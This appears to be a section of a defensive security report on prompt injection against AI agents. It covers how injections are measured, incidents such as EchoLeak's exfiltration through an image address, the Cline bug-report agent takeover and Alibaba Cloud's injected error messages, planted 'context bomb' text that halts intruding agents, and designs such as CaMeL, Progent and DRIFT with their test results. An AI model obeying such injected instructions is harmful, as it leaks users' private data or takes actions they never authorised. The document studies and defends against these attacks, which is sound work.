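Both web searches detect injections by matching phrases, so they miss any that are worded differently. Suppose the web contains 1,000 injections with a familiar phrase and 1,000 that read like ordinary office instructions. A search that finds 900 of the first kind and none of the second would make attackers look unsophisticated, even if the second kind did all the damage. Gemini couldn't correct this bias in Google's search because it received only the pages that the phrase search had flagged.

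The attacks Google found may therefore be crude partly because of how it searched. The 32% rise has the same limitation, because it measures growth in attempts that use known wording. More careful attacks could have grown much faster or not at all.

Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their search can miss disguised text and text in languages other than English. They also point out that a website could show an injection only to AI agents and give Common Crawl an ordinary page. Neither study covers private email, shared documents or support tickets, which are better ways for an attacker to reach a particular company.

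Attackers can also remove a page before anyone archives it. Khodayari and colleagues describe the injections as durable because, among pages that had injections in October 2025 and an archived copy from three months earlier, 93% already contained one in that copy. The 93% figure excludes injections that site owners had removed by October. In January 2026, the researchers opened the pages with injections in their visible or hidden elements and found that 34% of those injections had gone.

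The searches are good evidence that most easily recognised injections on the public web are jokes, experiments or protests against copying. They give only a minimum count of other kinds of injection.

### What operators can count in live traffic

An operator can count every alarm its detector raises and have staff check which ones were real. One such figure is Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05% for its weapons classifiers. At a million ordinary requests a day, that would mean 500 refusals. The rate measures the burden on users, but not how many attacks the classifiers stopped or missed.

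Meta's timings for Prompt Guard 2 cover one classifier scoring one text on one processor. In a live application, a user also waits for the network and for other requests in the queue, and an agent may need dozens of checks for one task. If 1% of checks take five seconds and an agent makes 50 of them one after another, about 40% of tasks will include at least one five-second wait, assuming that the slow checks are independent. An operator therefore needs to know how long the slowest checks take, as well as the average.

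### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is a prompt injection attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, developed the attack and reported the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) to Microsoft. Ravia (2025) gives the researchers' account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

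An outside attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it retrieved the email along with confidential material. The instructions made Copilot put some of that material into the web address of an image. The employee's browser automatically tried to load the image, which sent the data to the attacker without a click.

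Four safeguards stood in the way:

| Safeguard | What it was meant to do | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection classifier | Keep malicious text away from the model | The email seemed to address an employee and never mentioned AI |
| Link filter | Remove links and images that point outside the company | It didn't recognise every way of writing them |
| Browser restrictions | Load images only from approved addresses | An approved Microsoft service could fetch data from other addresses |
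| Source references | Show which documents Copilot had used | The email told its reader not to mention it |

Only the first of these is an injection detector. It failed against an instruction that read like routine office business, a kind of text that Nasr and colleagues later found very effective in the laboratory. Ravia, whose company sells a competing safeguard, says that getting past the detector was easy but doesn't report how many versions of the email the researchers tried. One successful email shows that the detector could fail but doesn't show how often it did.

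The failures of the link filter and the browser restrictions were closer to ordinary software errors. If a filter misses one way of writing a link, engineers can add that form to the filter, but they can't list every sentence that an attacker might write to an employee.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw in Copilot in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, before the public announcement on 11 June, so customers didn't have to do anything. The reported changes include removing some links and images from outside content and letting organisations stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. These changes block the attack even if the classifier still can't recognise the email.

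Reddy and Gujral's title calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. EchoLeak is evidence that a widely used product was vulnerable, but the attackers were researchers, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw.

### Other demonstrations, and a real intrusion

Researchers published two similar demonstrations in January 2026. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes how Miggo Security used a calendar invitation to make Gemini copy a user's private meetings into a new event. The sender could read that event in many company calendars. The attack started when the user asked an innocent question about their schedule.

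In the other demonstration, Zvika Babo of the security company Radware got ChatGPT to leak data from connected services such as Gmail. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that Babo and two colleagues had found an earlier leak, that OpenAI fixed it by restricting how ChatGPT could use web addresses, and that Babo then got around the restriction. Both companies had fixed these flaws by the time the details became public.

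Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing indirect injection tools to use against AI agents, so they may be catching up with researchers.

Cline, an open-source coding tool, suffered an intrusion in February 2026. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company's own account, says that developers had set up an AI agent to sort bug reports on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands on the computer where it worked, so an attacker could take over the agent by putting an instruction in a report's title. That computer shared stored files with Cline's release process, so the attacker could then steal the credentials for publishing new versions.

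In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan says he reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January and tried several more times to reach the company. Cline acted only after he published the details on 9 February. It removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong one and left a stolen credential active.

On 17 February, somebody used that credential to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program. The unauthorised version stayed available for about eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) cites an estimate from the company StepSecurity of about 4,000 downloads. Rizwan says that the release contained no malicious code and that nobody took user data.

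The unauthorised release happened, but the intruder only probably got in through prompt injection. Khan found suspicious failures in Cline's release process between 31 January and 3 February, and thinks someone may have used a tool he had published. He says it is unclear whether the intruder entered through the bug-report agent, although that was the most obvious route. Rizwan explains how such an attack could work but doesn't identify the bug report used to carry it out.

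If Khan has read the traces correctly, the intruder had access to the release process about two weeks before the unauthorised release. An intruder who wanted to stay hidden could have waited longer.

### An injection from a trusted supplier

Injected text can also come from a company that the user has good reason to trust. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool could show error messages to some customers' AI agents that told them to send back the user's login name and internet address, as well as the agent's task, instructions and tools.

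A developer noticed the messages after about an hour of normal use. Alibaba Cloud confirmed in December 2026 that it had sent them, described them as a measure against automated abuse, and said it would stop returning such prompts. The developer supplied none of the information, and there is no evidence that any agent did.

The messages were an attempt to make customers' agents do something the customers hadn't asked for, though the case was neither a researcher's demonstration nor a clear crime. They came from Alibaba's own servers and looked like a technical requirement. A detector that skips text from trusted suppliers would not have checked them, and one that reads error messages would have to distinguish this demand from ordinary instructions for fixing a failed request.

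### Planting text that makes an AI agent stop

Someone who wants to stop an AI agent can deliberately set off its safeguards. The security company Tracebit tested this as a defence against agents that break into cloud accounts. In its working paper *Context Bombs* (July 2026), researchers put a short text about a sensitive subject in a decoy password store. An intruding agent searching for passwords would read the text, and either the model would refuse to continue or its developer's filter would stop it.

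Five models attacked a purpose-built Amazon cloud account with about 300 resources and ten possible attack paths. Some of the 152 runs used accounts with no decoys, and the rest used accounts with one decoy containing the text.

| Result of the attack | No decoy | Decoy with text |
|---|---|---|
| Full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Full administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
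| At least one attack path completed | 91% | 15% |

Claude Opus 4.8 gained full administrator access in 93% of runs without the decoy and in none with it. Decoy texts about sensitive biological topics worked on the American models, while those about topics politically sensitive in China worked on Chinese models run by Chinese providers.

The effect is large, but the test has limitations. If the runs were evenly divided, each model had only about 15 in each condition, so zero successes would be consistent with a true rate of up to 18%. The test also had no decoy containing harmless text, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the decoy itself. None of the attackers adapted, whereas a person running such an agent could filter out the text before the model reads it or switch to a model with fewer restrictions. Tracebit, which sells the feature, acknowledges that it won't stop every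 attacker.

Malware authors have used similar methods to protect their programs. Tracebit cites a 2025 report by the security company Check Point about malware containing instructions for AI tools to classify it as harmless. It also cites the company Socket, which found malicious software packages containing text designed to make an AI model refuse to analyse them.

These cases matter to any operator whose detector halts work whenever it raises an alarm. If the finance assistant abandons a batch of 200 emails after one alarm, an outsider can block the whole batch with a single message. Setting aside only the flagged email and continuing would limit the block to the outsider's own message.

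To do this, the application has to identify which item caused the alarm. That is easy when a detector scores each email separately, but if the model's developer stops the whole exchange and returns only an error, the operator may have to rerun the batch in smaller groups to find the item.

Continuing after a refusal can also be dangerous. If a malware scanner treats a model's refusal as a clean result, an attacker can get a malicious file through by causing a refusal. The scanner should record the file as unchecked and hold it until another tool or a person has examined it.

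Making a detector harder to evade doesn't make it harder to trigger on purpose. A classifier that reliably blocks text about biological weapons will also stop an agent when a stranger puts such text in a file the agent has to read. Companies that plant such text risk stopping their own agents. Tracebit suggests choosing text that affects only models the company doesn't use, and putting it where an agent with a specific task is unlikely to look.

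### Attacks that never become incident reports

Public reports cover only attacks that somebody noticed and decided to disclose. Suppose one company faces 1,000 injections and its detector stops 990. Staff notice one of the ten that succeed and publish an account of it. A second company has no detector and faces ten injections, all of which succeed, and its staff also notice and publish one. The public record would contain one incident from each company, although the first stopped 99% of its attacks and the second stopped none.

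Demonstrations give a similarly incomplete picture, because researchers publish the attack that worked and rarely mention the products they failed to break.

The incidents at Cline and Alibaba Cloud also left obvious signs. Cline's intruder installed an unexpected program on users' computers, and Alibaba's messages interrupted a developer's work. However, a false summary that changes a supplier's bank details might look like a clerical error or ordinary invoice fraud. The company could investigate the payment without checking what its assistant had read.

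An operator can look for missed attacks by reading a random sample of the requests that its detector allowed. If one request in 10,000 is an attack and the detector misses a tenth of them, only about one allowed request in 100,000 is a missed attack, so a sample of 10,000 has roughly a 10% chance of containing any. Staff would have to read about 300,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing one, and it would be difficult to recognise if it looked like the email in EchoLeak.

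## Designs that limit harm without recognising the attack

Operators can limit what an undetected attack can do, even though they can't count the attacks their detectors miss. For example, they can set a rule against sending email outside the company. Some security specialists argue that such limits should be the main defence, with detection only supporting them.

### The case against relying on detection

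David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks a model that reads strangers' text will always carry some risk of obeying it. An organisation can make this less likely and less damaging, but if it can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

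He therefore wants designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards, ordinary software rules that don't depend on a model's judgement. He recommends a principle from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails the finance department has no right to read its mailbox, so an assistant shouldn't be able to read it while processing the stranger's email. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025), describes six designs with a similar aim. Their main requirement, quoted in Willison's newsletter, is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

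In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. He is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is a failing grade. He lists more than a dozen products that researchers had exploited through this combination. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the way data was sent out. But no single vendor can do that for users who connect tools from several suppliers, so he advises those users to avoid the combination.

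Willison's argument is about stolen data. An injection that tells an agent to delete files needs no way to send information out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on his argument and covers this case too. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
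- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

The finance assistant has all three properties. The company could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from private data, or let it write only to trusted recipients. If the task needs all three, Meta requires a person's approval or another reliable check. An agent can also change which properties it has during a session. For example, it could search the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

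Meta acknowledges that a user may approve a request without thinking, and that the rule doesn't prevent less serious results of an injection, such as misinformation in the agent's answer. An agent with only two of the properties can still do damage. For example, one that reads strangers' web pages and posts in public could spread an attacker's message without access to private data. Meta recommends several layers of defence and lists its own detectors, including Prompt Guard, among the complements to the rule.

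### One mail task in CaMeL

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, lets an agent have all three properties but controls how data moves between tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that it extends his 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

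Suppose a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a short program. The program fetches the latest email, has the quarantined model find Bob's address in it, and sends a reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is the software that runs the program, fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
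3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a fixed policy that mail may go only to trusted recipients. If the address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the software can ask the user to approve it.

Suppose an attacker wrote the email and hid an instruction in it to forward every message about payments. This would fail, because the quarantined model has no tools to forward messages and the program has no forwarding step. The attacker could instead trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address as Bob's. In Willison's original design, if the task had been to send Bob a document, the attacker would have received it. In CaMeL, the policy catches the unfamiliar address, even though no part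 of the system has recognised the email as an attack.

Most of the protection in the last step comes from the policy, so a careless policy can still let data leak. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares the design with a sandbox, which restricts what a whole program may do. If a sandbox permits email at all, an injected prompt can send sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL instead checks each tool call using the origin of its data. The paper also warns that CaMeL's restricted form of Python keeps features that make it hard to prove where information can flow.

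### Untrusted text passed between agents

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, a workplace chat service. A second agent fetched the data from a database where they had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to a third agent that sent messages.

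The third agent treated the entire request as coming from its user and wrote a plan that included the outside email. Each agent had kept to its own plan, but untrusted text had become a trusted instruction as it passed between them. A policy on recipients might have blocked the email, but the researchers ran CaMeL without one.

Their repair gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. They tested it on five models with 949 attack cases each. The attacks' average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and zero with the repaired version. The test used a fixed set of attacks, and one model, GPT-5.5, resisted all of them without CaMeL, so the argument for the repair's design is a better reason to trust it than the test results are. That argument shows that untrusted text can't add steps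 to any agent's plan if the interpreter tracks data correctly, but the researchers concede that the current interpreter can miss some indirect dependencies.

Even with a correct interpreter, untrusted data can determine which of the plan's steps run. If a user asks the assistant to accept any meeting invitation that mentions the budget, a stranger can get an invitation accepted by mentioning the budget.

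### An adaptive test of Progent

Detectors that did well against fixed attacks often failed against attackers who adapted. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) warns that most of the evidence for CaMeL and similar designs also comes from fixed attacks. The paper describes how to test such designs against an attacker who knows the defence, but applies the method to only one, Progent.

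Progent checks the name and arguments of each tool call against rules before the call runs. Software applies the rules mechanically, but a language model writes them for each task and can loosen them as tool results arrive. Narisetty and colleagues attacked that model. They injected text that described the attacker's action as a harmless, necessary step that the user had already authorised, hoping the model would add it to the permitted actions.

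The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that also wrote the rules. The researchers took eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites, paired each task with every attack goal in its suite, and ran each pair three times. The table gives average percentages.

| | No defence, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded: banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
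| Attacks that succeeded: Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Attacks that succeeded: office work | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Attacks that succeeded: average** | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| **User tasks completed: average** | 45.2 | 27.1 | 25.8 |

In this test, Progent cut the success of the fixed attack to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better on average. Its developers had reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% for their own adaptive attacks, using GPT-4o. But the agent completed two-fifths fewer tasks with Progent than without, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls.

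The security result is weaker than it looks, because the adaptive attack worked less well than the fixed one on Slack and only slightly better on banking. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the wording meant to fool the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey the injection. The attack also used a single template that nobody revised when it failed. The office tasks add no evidence about Progent, because the agent ignored every injection even without a defence.

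Narisetty and colleagues call their result one small data point. They didn't test CaMeL, whose developers had shown that it can leak information indirectly, for example through an error that the attacker triggers. They also left out attacks that use only permitted tools. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools based on this kind of design.

### What the designs cost in completed tasks

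CaMeL's developers reported modest drawbacks. According to the figures cited by Narisetty and colleagues, an agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, and used nearly three times as many tokens with it. But only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing new information, so the test suits a design that fixes the plan at the start.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks that all require such changes. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from an outside source, such as a checkout page telling the agent to log in first. The table shows the paper's results for GPT-4o, including those for three detectors. The attack uses a standard fixed template.

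| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Protect AI's detector | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |

CaMeL's score of zero was almost guaranteed by the choice of tasks, since every task needs something that CaMeL forbids. The result shows which work CaMeL can't do, but not how common that work is. An operator would need to know what share of its own users' requests the assistant could plan in advance, such as paying a named bill, and what share are too open-ended, such as "deal with whatever this supplier needs".

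DRIFT makes a plan in advance and uses a model to remove suspicious instructions from tool results. It kept more of the agent's usefulness because it can revise its plan. Progent did badly because the model that writes its rules struggled to assign permissions for more than 30 tools, and its mistakes accumulated until the agent could use almost no tools.

The detectors also made the agent less useful. Protect AI's detector and PIGuard blocked helpful instructions along with the malicious ones. Prompt Guard 2 preserved the agent's usefulness when there was no attack, but it stopped few attacks. When it raised an alarm, the software discarded the whole tool result, including information the agent needed.

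As models improve, CaMeL may lower their task completion rates by less. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on multi-step tasks involving industrial equipment, where it lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. A stronger model can write a program that handles more situations in advance. It still can't plan for an action when the need for it becomes clear only after reading the data, which was the problem in most of the failures they examined.

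### Where these designs need help from detection

A policy on actions does little against jailbreaks, because CaMeL builds its plan from the user's own request. If the user wants instructions for making a weapon, the harm is in the answer, so there is no tool call to block. This doesn't refute Willison's argument, since he treats jailbreaking as a separate problem from prompt injection, but an operator may have to deal with both. A public chatbot with no tools and no private data satisfies the Rule of Two but is still exposed to jailbreaks.

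The same gap appears when an injection changes only what the assistant tells its user, as with the false bank account in the invoice example. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers exclude such harms from its aims.

Somebody also has to write the policies for each application and keep them up to date, a burden that CaMeL's developers acknowledge. Willison is nervous about any system that requires users to do this, because after two decades in application security he still finds Amazon's cloud permissions confusing. The labels can also be wrong. The designs generally treat whatever the user types as trusted, but a user may paste in text from a stranger. Narisetty and colleagues report that FIDES, another design that labels data, treats data as "trusted" if its label is forgotten.

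Even a well-written policy may permit the harmful action. Similarly, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that credentials may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) measured the problem at Amazon with 90 simulated cases. In one, the user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence lists $1,074.99 as the correct amount. The agent needs the refund tool to pay either amount, so a rule about which tools it may use can't prevent the overpayment.

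The table gives averages across five models.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |
| DRIFT's detection and removal alone | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| All of DRIFT | 7.0% | 88.9% |

Progent barely helped. In the two models examined closely, it blocked only 8 of the 116 harmful calls the agents attempted. CaMeL stopped nearly every attack because it required values such as refund amounts to come from trusted fields, but it left the agent almost useless. Zhang and colleagues wrote CaMeL's policies and labels themselves, so a different set might have let more harmless work through.

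Detection gave the best compromise in this test. DRIFT's removal model cut successful attacks by more than half without reducing the number of completed tasks, and adding DRIFT's checks on the agent's plan made the agent less useful without making it safer. But the removal model was much better at catching instructions than false claims. Direct attempts to set the agent's goal succeeded 2.4% of the time, while false statements about the current situation, such as the authorised amount, succeeded 12.1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also reworded the attacks to evade a separate detector and found the same pattern. None of the attacks were adapted to DRIFT itself, so a determined attacker might do considerably better.

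### What a detector adds beside a policy

When a policy prevents an attack from doing harm, the people it protects may not find out that the attack happened. In the mail task, the hidden instruction to forward payment messages had no effect, so neither the user nor the security team learned of it. The same attacker may be writing to a colleague whose assistant has weaker limits. If a detector flags the email, the team can look for other copies and warn the sender's other targets.

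Alarms also help staff investigate an attack. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full inputs and outputs and all its tool calls. He expects attackers to need several tries, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack early. A log of blocked calls shows what the assistant tried to do, and a detector's alarm can point to the passage that probably caused it. With both, staff can work out much faster which email to remove and what else the assistant did after reading it.

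A detector can also reduce the number of attacks that reach the policy, which matters most when the policy asks a person to decide. CaMeL's developers worry that users who receive too many requests for approval will start agreeing to everything. Suppose 1,000 emails a year contain injections that each produce a request, and a tired clerk approves 5% of those requests, or 50. If a detector removes 90% of these emails first, the clerk receives 100 of the requests and approves five. The benefit would be smaller if the emails that get past the detector are also more convincing to people. If the clerk approved 20% of those requests, 20 attacks would be approved. The detector also doesn't reduce the number of harmless requests, which probably cause most of the fatigue.

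With a policy in place, the detector doesn't have to block everything it flags. The operator can let a suspicious email through to an assistant that cannot act on it, and record the alarm for staff to read later. A false alarm then takes a few minutes of someone's time instead of causing an invoice to be lost, so the operator can set a lower threshold than if the detector were the only defence.
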